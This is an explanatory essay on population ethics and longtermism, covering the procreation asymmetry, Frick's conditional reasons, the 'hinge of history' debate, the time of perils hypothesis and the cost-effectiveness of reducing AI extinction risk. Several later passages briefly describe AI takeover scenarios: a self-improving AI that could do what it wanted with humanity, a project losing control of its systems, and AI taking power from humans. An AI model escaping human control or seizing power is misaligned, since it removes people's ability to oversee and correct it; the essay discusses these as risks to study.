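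### From Wilma to the present generation

Campbell and Kaczmarek do not discuss extinction, but their argument applies to it if we put the present generation in Wilma's place and all later people in Pebbles's. Present people could have no descendants, have descendants and leave them a ruined planet, or make large sacrifices so that their descendants live well. Suppose present people would be slightly better off with neglected descendants than with none, because somebody would look after them in old age. Suppose also that the descendants would gain more in total from the sacrifices than present people would lose. This second condition is easy to meet when there are many descendants. For example, a gain of more than one point for each of a trillion people outweighs a loss of 100 points for each of ten billion.

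On all four theories, the present generation could then avoid wrongdoing only by continuing the species and making the sacrifices. This is surprising because people usually expect the asymmetry to permit extinction.

Longtermists should not take much comfort from this. The supposed duty depends on present people benefiting from having descendants and neglecting them, which is a bizarre reason to continue the species. The duty also disappears if extinction would be best for people now alive. Frick describes Jonathan Glover's example of a drug that would make everyone infertile but so happy that they wouldn't mind. If taking it were best for present people, all four theories would permit them to take it, though Glover thinks this would be wrong.

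### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick (2020) explains the asymmetry differently in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*. He argues that earlier explanations failed because they assumed that well-being is something to promote, so that more of it is always better. He thinks our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. The Institute for Futures Studies describes this as one of the most developed non-consequentialist accounts of population ethics.

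He compares having children to making promises. If you promise to water a neighbour's plants, you should water them. You can avoid breaking the promise by keeping it or by never making it. So you have a reason not to make promises you will break, but no reason to make promises just to keep them. Likewise, we have a reason to ensure that, if we create someone, her life is worth living. We act against this reason if we create a miserable person, but we comply with it equally well by creating a happy person or nobody.

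If Frick is right, we could still have strong reasons to give AI systems good values for the sake of whoever will live under them, but not to make sure that anyone will exist. This is an inference from his account, and it is compatible with much of longtermism but not with the usual case for preventing extinction.

Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones but think it fails as an explanation. They argue that it relies on a further, unexplained asymmetry that in effect restates the original. A utilitarian could consistently accept Frick's conditional reason and add that we also have a reason to create happy people. Frick has to deny this additional reason, and that denial is the part of the asymmetry that needed explaining.

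Others have made similar criticisms. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a forum post, argues that Frick builds in the asymmetry by considering only how a person's welfare could count against a possible world, not in its favour. Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, criticises arguments that rely on analogies like the one with promises.

Even if these critics are right, someone who finds the asymmetry obvious could accept it without an explanation, as we do many moral beliefs. But she would then have fewer reasons to give a longtermist who doesn't share her intuition.

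### Benefiting someone by creating her

Longtermists might try to answer the asymmetry by arguing that we benefit happy people by creating them. Ingmar Persson argues for this from the premise that non-existence is neither good nor bad overall for a merely possible person. Since something good for her is better for her than something neither good nor bad, he concludes that a good life would be better for her than never existing.

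Bykvist and Campbell (2020), in *Persson's merely possible persons*, object that the argument has false premises and is invalid. One thing can be better for someone than another only if both have some value for her, just as one thing can be warmer than another only if both have a temperature. The number seven has no temperature, so it is neither warmer nor colder than a cup of tea. Similarly, non-existence has no value for a person who never exists, which is different from having a value of zero. Bykvist (2007), in *The benefits of coming into existence*, had already argued that we can still benefit people by creating them, because we can create things that are good for them. He and Campbell defend these non-comparative benefits in the later paper.

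Persson published a reply in 2021. In the same dispute, Greaves and J. Cusbert (2021) defend the possibility that existence is better for someone than non-existence. They suggest that such claims compare possible lives and don't require the person to exist in both outcomes.

For longtermists, however, whether benefits of this kind give us reasons to act matters more than which side is right. Frick agrees that being created with a life worth living benefits a person, but he denies that this is a reason to create her. So even if Bykvist and Campbell are right, their view does not affect the asymmetry.

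### Preserving humanity for its own sake

Frick wants to avoid the conclusion that extinction would be fine, so he argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not only because it is useful to someone. We spend millions on saving rare species and dying languages without thinking that their survival must benefit anyone. Humanity is capable of morality, science and art, so it seems at least as worthy of preservation. He therefore thinks each generation has a moral reason to help humanity survive as long as possible, though this reason could give way if future lives would not be worth living.

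The philosopher James Lenman has challenged this kind of argument. He asks why it is better to have more generations of white rhinos if it is no better to have more of them alive at once. He also asks whether, if jazz is valuable, we should regret that nobody played it in the sixteenth century. Frick replies that Lenman treats final value as something to maximise. Someone who cherishes Aboriginal culture wants it to survive, but need not want it to have as many members as possible or wish that it had begun earlier.

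This reply is attractive, but it cannot support the enormous numbers in the longtermist argument. If what matters is humanity's survival, a future with ten billion people in each century is not a thousand times better than one with ten million. Longtermists who accept Frick's argument have a reason to prevent extinction, but they need another argument to show that doing so should take priority over everything else.

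Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, questions whether we should add a final value for humanity at all. He imagines a future in which half of all lives are barely worth living and the other half are barely not worth living, so that total well-being is exactly zero. If humanity has final value, this future is presumably better than extinction. If making one of the good lives slightly bad is enough to stop the future being better than extinction, then humanity's final value is tiny. If it is not enough, we can keep making lives worse until all of them are barely not worth living, and Fanciullo expects defenders of final value to agree that extinction would then be better. The future must stop being better than extinction at some point, and he thinks any point they choose would be arbitrary.

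They could say that some of these futures are neither better than extinction, nor worse, nor equally good. Fanciullo replies that they must still say where futures start to be worse than extinction. He prefers the simpler view that only the welfare of future people matters. On that view, the verdict changes when total well-being reaches zero.

His objection seems too strong. Nobody can say exactly how many people's comfort we should sacrifice to save a language, but that doesn't show that languages have no value of their own. People who accept the stronger version of the asymmetry also can't use Fanciullo's alternative, because it counts future happy lives as a reason for survival. Mogensen's point about greedy neutrality is a more serious problem for them. Even if humanity's survival is valuable in itself, the neutral lives that come with it might keep the outcome from being better overall.

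"Universal Procreation Rights and Future Generations" (2025), by Campbell, Kolk and Mosquera, argues for limiting procreation rights, according to its abstract on PhilPeople. If every couple had four children who survived to have four of their own, a population of eight billion would pass eight trillion in ten generations. Long before that, people would have to have fewer children than their ancestors did. Humanity can last without growing, and someone who wants it to last may therefore have reason to want smaller families now, so that later generations have the same opportunity to have children.

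## The "hinge of history" article, existential risk and AI

Even if it would be good for humanity to last, it might be better to leave protecting it to later generations, who will probably be richer and know more. Longtermists often answer that our time is special. Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history." He thought the coming centuries would be the most dangerous in our history, but that if we acted wisely and survived them, our descendants could spread through the galaxy.

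Campbell examined this idea in a 2025 survey article with Joe Roussos, Julia Adler, Emma Engström, Karim Jebari and Anders Sandberg. They assess six definitions of the hinge of history from the writings of philosophers, futurists and activists, and propose another based on decision theory. They ask whether each definition puts human agency at the centre, is relevant to decisions, and has implications for the use of resources. None of the definitions fully meets all three criteria.

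A definition of the hinge of history could fail in different ways. If the hinge is the century with the highest extinction risk, a century in which an unstoppable comet was approaching would qualify, although nothing anyone did would make a difference. If it is whichever period turns out to have affected the future most, only historians in the distant future could identify it, so the people living through it couldn't use the definition to decide anything. Parfit's own claim is about several centuries, so it doesn't help a donor decide whether to spend her money today or leave it to her grandchildren.

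The six authors conclude that the "hinge of history" metaphor is rhetorically powerful, but that attempts to make it precise are either vague or give no practical guidance. They still think existential risks need urgent attention. In their view, we can justify strong action without showing that the present is the most critical moment in history, and looking at specific risks and decisions is more productive.

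### Are we unusually influential?

The best-known attempt to make Parfit's claim precise is MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), a chapter in *Ethics and Existence*, one of the collections Campbell co-edited. MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as how much expected good one can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it. He chose this definition because longtermists have a strong reason to wait. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, and a delay of that length hardly matters if civilisation could last for billions of years. Spending now therefore makes sense only if the opportunities are unusually good.

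On this definition, knowledge matters as well as opportunity. A hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a time MacAskill calls pivotal but not influential.

He then argues that we are very unlikely to be among the most influential people ever. He says that before looking at any evidence, we should treat ourselves as random members of the human population, past and future. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the probability that any one of us is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in a hundred million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. For a clinical trial that just reaches statistical significance, that ratio is about three, and the arguments that AI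 or engineered pathogens make this century decisive are much less formal.

MacAskill thinks it more likely that we have made a mistake. If somebody says they have shuffled a pack of cards and then deals it in perfect order, you should suspect that they didn't shuffle it. Our own time also seems important to us because we can see what is happening in it. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese philosopher Li Si told his ruler that the chance to unify the world under the Qin was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

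Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill is discussing a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought that our time matters because our survival is in doubt. MacAskill's version is that we are among the most influential of an astronomical number of people, which can be true only if humanity survives. If we knew that it was true, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent.

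Taking that doubt seriously changes the probabilities. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people (Mogensen's figure) is the last. If it is, one in every 7,700 of them is among the million most influential people alive now or in the future. This possibility alone gives each of us a 1 in 77,000 chance of being one of the million, which is over ten trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

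A probability of 1 in 77,000 is still low, and raising it to one in ten would take evidence with a Bayes factor of more than 8,000. But the same reasoning gives a more striking result if we compare generations instead of individuals. If there is a 10 per cent chance that ours is the last generation, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that it is the most influential one from now on, because there would be no others. This isn't really what people mean by the hinge of history, but it shows how much MacAskill's enormous odds depend on assuming that humanity survives.

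MacAskill's second argument is that people have become more influential over time as their knowledge has improved, so future people will probably be more influential than we are. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing of most existential risks and held moral views that we would now deplore, so she would have done better to pass her money on to us.

Mogensen objects that this depends on an unclear distinction between investing and direct spending. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment, but he seems to count shaping people's values through religious institutions as direct spending. If investing meant using resources for the sake of the distant future, as would be natural, then everything longtermists do for the distant future would be investment, and they would have no choice to make between investing and spending. MacAskill designed his definition to help donors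 with this choice, but it is vague about the distinction they need to make it. This fits what Roussos and colleagues found about definitions of the hinge in general.

MacAskill has since changed his mind. He now thinks that humanity is entering one of the most critical periods in its history, and that decisions made in the next few years could affect outcomes millions of years from now.

### Will extinction risk fall?

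Longtermists don't need to claim that this is the most important time in history, but the enormous value they place on preventing extinction depends on how risky later centuries will be. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (2025), Jebari and Adler, who co-wrote the hinge article with four others, define the time of perils hypothesis as the combination of two claims. The first is that extinction risk is much higher now than in the past. The second is that if humanity survives the next few centuries, the risk will fall permanently to very low levels. People rarely dispute the first claim, but the second is controversial.

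The philosopher David Thorstad has shown why the second claim matters so much. Suppose each century that humanity survives has the same value, and the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century. If we survive this one, the expected value of this and all later centuries is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1/0.2 = 5 centuries.

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, raises our chance of getting those five centuries by 2 percentage points. That is worth 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, or a tenth of one century's value.

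You might expect the cut to be worth more if the risk were higher, but it isn't. At 40 per cent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth removes 4 percentage points, but the future we save is worth only 1/0.4 = 2.5 centuries, and 0.04 × 2.5 is again 0.1. In general, if the risk in every century is r, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

f × r × 1/r = f centuries.

So even eliminating this century's existential risk would be worth only as much as one century, which is a lot, since a century contains billions of lives, but not astronomical.

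Suppose that the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one. The future we save is then worth 1/0.001 = 1,000 centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, is worth 20 centuries, which is 200 times as much as before. The table shows how the value of the same cut depends on the risk in later centuries.

| Extinction risk after this century | Value of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent |
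|---|---|
| 20 per cent per century forever | 0.1 centuries |
| 1 per cent per century | 2 centuries |
| 0.1 per cent per century | 20 centuries |
| 20 per cent for one more century, then 0.1 per cent | 16 centuries |
| 20 per cent for nine more centuries, then 0.1 per cent | 2.8 centuries |

The fourth row supports Roussos and colleagues. If the next century will be as dangerous as this one, ours is not uniquely important, but reducing the risk now is still worth 16 centuries. The longtermist case depends on the danger ending fairly soon and the risk being very low afterwards.

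These figures assume that later centuries are no more valuable than this one, but longtermists often expect the population to grow and everyone's lives to improve. If each century is 10 per cent more valuable than the one before, the cut in the first row is worth about 0.17 centuries instead of 0.1. If value grows by 25 per cent or more per century forever, the sum is infinite even with constant risk. So one could defend the astronomical value of preventing extinction without the time of perils hypothesis, but only by assuming that growth continues for a very long time.

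Jebari and Adler illustrate the problem with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of such a catastrophe within 1,000 years would be 84 per cent. They agree with Thorstad that people who expect the risk to fall have said very little about why, beyond suggesting that humanity will become wiser.

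Their own explanation is that the world will probably come under a single system of governance. This could be a voluntary union of countries rather than a world state, as long as it made war between states much less likely, settled disputes with an authority its members saw as legitimate, and helped them cooperate. Such a system would reduce the danger of nuclear war and end the arms races that lead governments to neglect safety. The Soviet Union, for example, could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and its bioweapons programme accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979. Jebari and Adler expect the same pressures to make AI more dangerous, because competing countries are likely to develop it too hastily and regulate it too little.

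They draw on theories of international relations to argue that such a system is likely to emerge. Some realists, who think that states care above all about security, have argued that nuclear weapons make it too dangerous for states to remain without a common authority. Daniel Deudney, who belongs to this tradition, prefers a federation in which several separate authorities must agree before anyone can use the weapons. Alexander Wendt argues that people and states want others to recognise them as equals, and that only a world state can guarantee this. He guesses that one will emerge within about 200 years.

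This is a more definite mechanism than wisdom, but it may not be enough. Jebari and Adler admit that it is hard to predict how much global governance would reduce the risk, and the table shows that the amount matters a great deal. A fall to 1 per cent per century would be a huge achievement, but it would make today's efforts only a tenth as valuable as a fall to 0.1 per cent would. Some dangers would also remain even if states were no longer rivals. A single worldwide AI project could still lose control of its systems, and a world government could become a permanent tyranny.

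### Other ways to improve the distant future

Even if the risk does fall, preventing extinction isn't necessarily the best way to help future people. The economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argued in 2025 that, in standard models of population, other interventions can also have lasting benefits and be at least as cost-effective.

For example, suppose the population grows at a rate that doesn't depend on its size. If we prevent a disaster that would have killed 1 per cent of people in every age group, all later generations will be about 1 per cent larger than they would have been. That adds roughly as many expected lives as a 1 per cent increase in the probability of survival, such as from 80 to 80.8 per cent. Extinction would be a much bigger loss, but smaller disasters might be easier to prevent.

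The comparison is less favourable if the population has an upper limit, because survivors of a disaster could then have more children until numbers recovered, whereas extinction is irreversible. But permanently raising the limit would also benefit all later generations. So whether extinction risk deserves priority depends partly on demography, not only on whether we care about future people.

The quality of the future may matter as much as its length. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that people who care equally about all times should also try to influence the values, institutions and distribution of power that might become permanent this century. MacAskill's chapter describes an extreme version of this concern, which he associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI that can improve its own intelligence might become more capable than all of humanity within days or weeks, and could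 then do what it wanted with the human species. If humans managed to control it, their values would determine how it used the resources of the accessible universe.

On this view, preventing extinction is only part of the task. Humanity could survive the arrival of superintelligent AI and still have a terrible future if the people who controlled the AI had terrible values.

### AI risk and people alive today

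Campbell seems to have written nothing about AI on his own. His profile page at the Institute for Futures Studies describes his current work as weighing the effects of a larger population on climate change. Several of his colleagues do work on AI. According to the institute's annual report, *Verksamhetsrapport 2024*, Moa Bursell studies AI in hiring, Jason Tucker studies it in health care, and Anandi Hattiangadi has a grant to investigate how to define artificial general intelligence.

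Two of Campbell's co-authors on the hinge article are closer to the debate about existential risk. Jebari is writing about the hidden assumptions in discussions of superintelligence, according to his profile page at the Institute for Futures Studies (*Karim Jebari*). Sandberg gave a seminar at the institute on AI and government. The abstract, *Serf's up* (Sandberg, 2023), describes law as a system that lets people coordinate when they could not do so individually. AI might provide a more powerful system of this kind, but it could take power away from humans, or work so well that it becomes rational for them to hand over their autonomy. Sandberg calls the second possibility "the serfdom conclusion". Neither outcome requires anyone to die, so a policy aimed only at preventing extinction could fail to prevent either.

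Many people who worry about AI think it could kill everyone. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published on 3 October, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) puts the chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. This is one expert's personal judgement, but anyone who gives it even some weight has a reason to worry that does not depend on the distant future.

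Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have developed this argument for governments, which already use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on protecting their citizens. About eight billion people are alive today. If AI would otherwise kill all of them with some probability, then lowering that probability by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 lives.

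Nobody needs to accept the total view, or believe that creating happy people is good, to care about this. The procreation asymmetry is irrelevant because these people already exist. It also doesn't matter whether we live at the hinge of history, or whether extinction risk will be lower in the year 3000. This is a strong example of what Roussos and colleagues mean when they say that we can justify urgent action by looking at specific risks.

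How high a priority this makes AI risk depends on the cost of reducing it. Greaves and colleagues suppose that £1 billion in grants would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 per cent. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the grants would save an expected 80,000 people now alive, at £12,500 each. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at around $10 million, so by their standards the grants would be exceptionally good value.

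On Greaves and colleagues' figures, the best short-term charities save a life for about £2,500, which is five times as many present lives as the grants save for the same money. A donor who counts only people alive today should therefore prefer the charities, but the grants are far better if she also counts future people. The grants would save more present lives than the charities if they were a little over five times as effective as Greaves and colleagues suppose, and nobody knows their real effect nearly that precisely.
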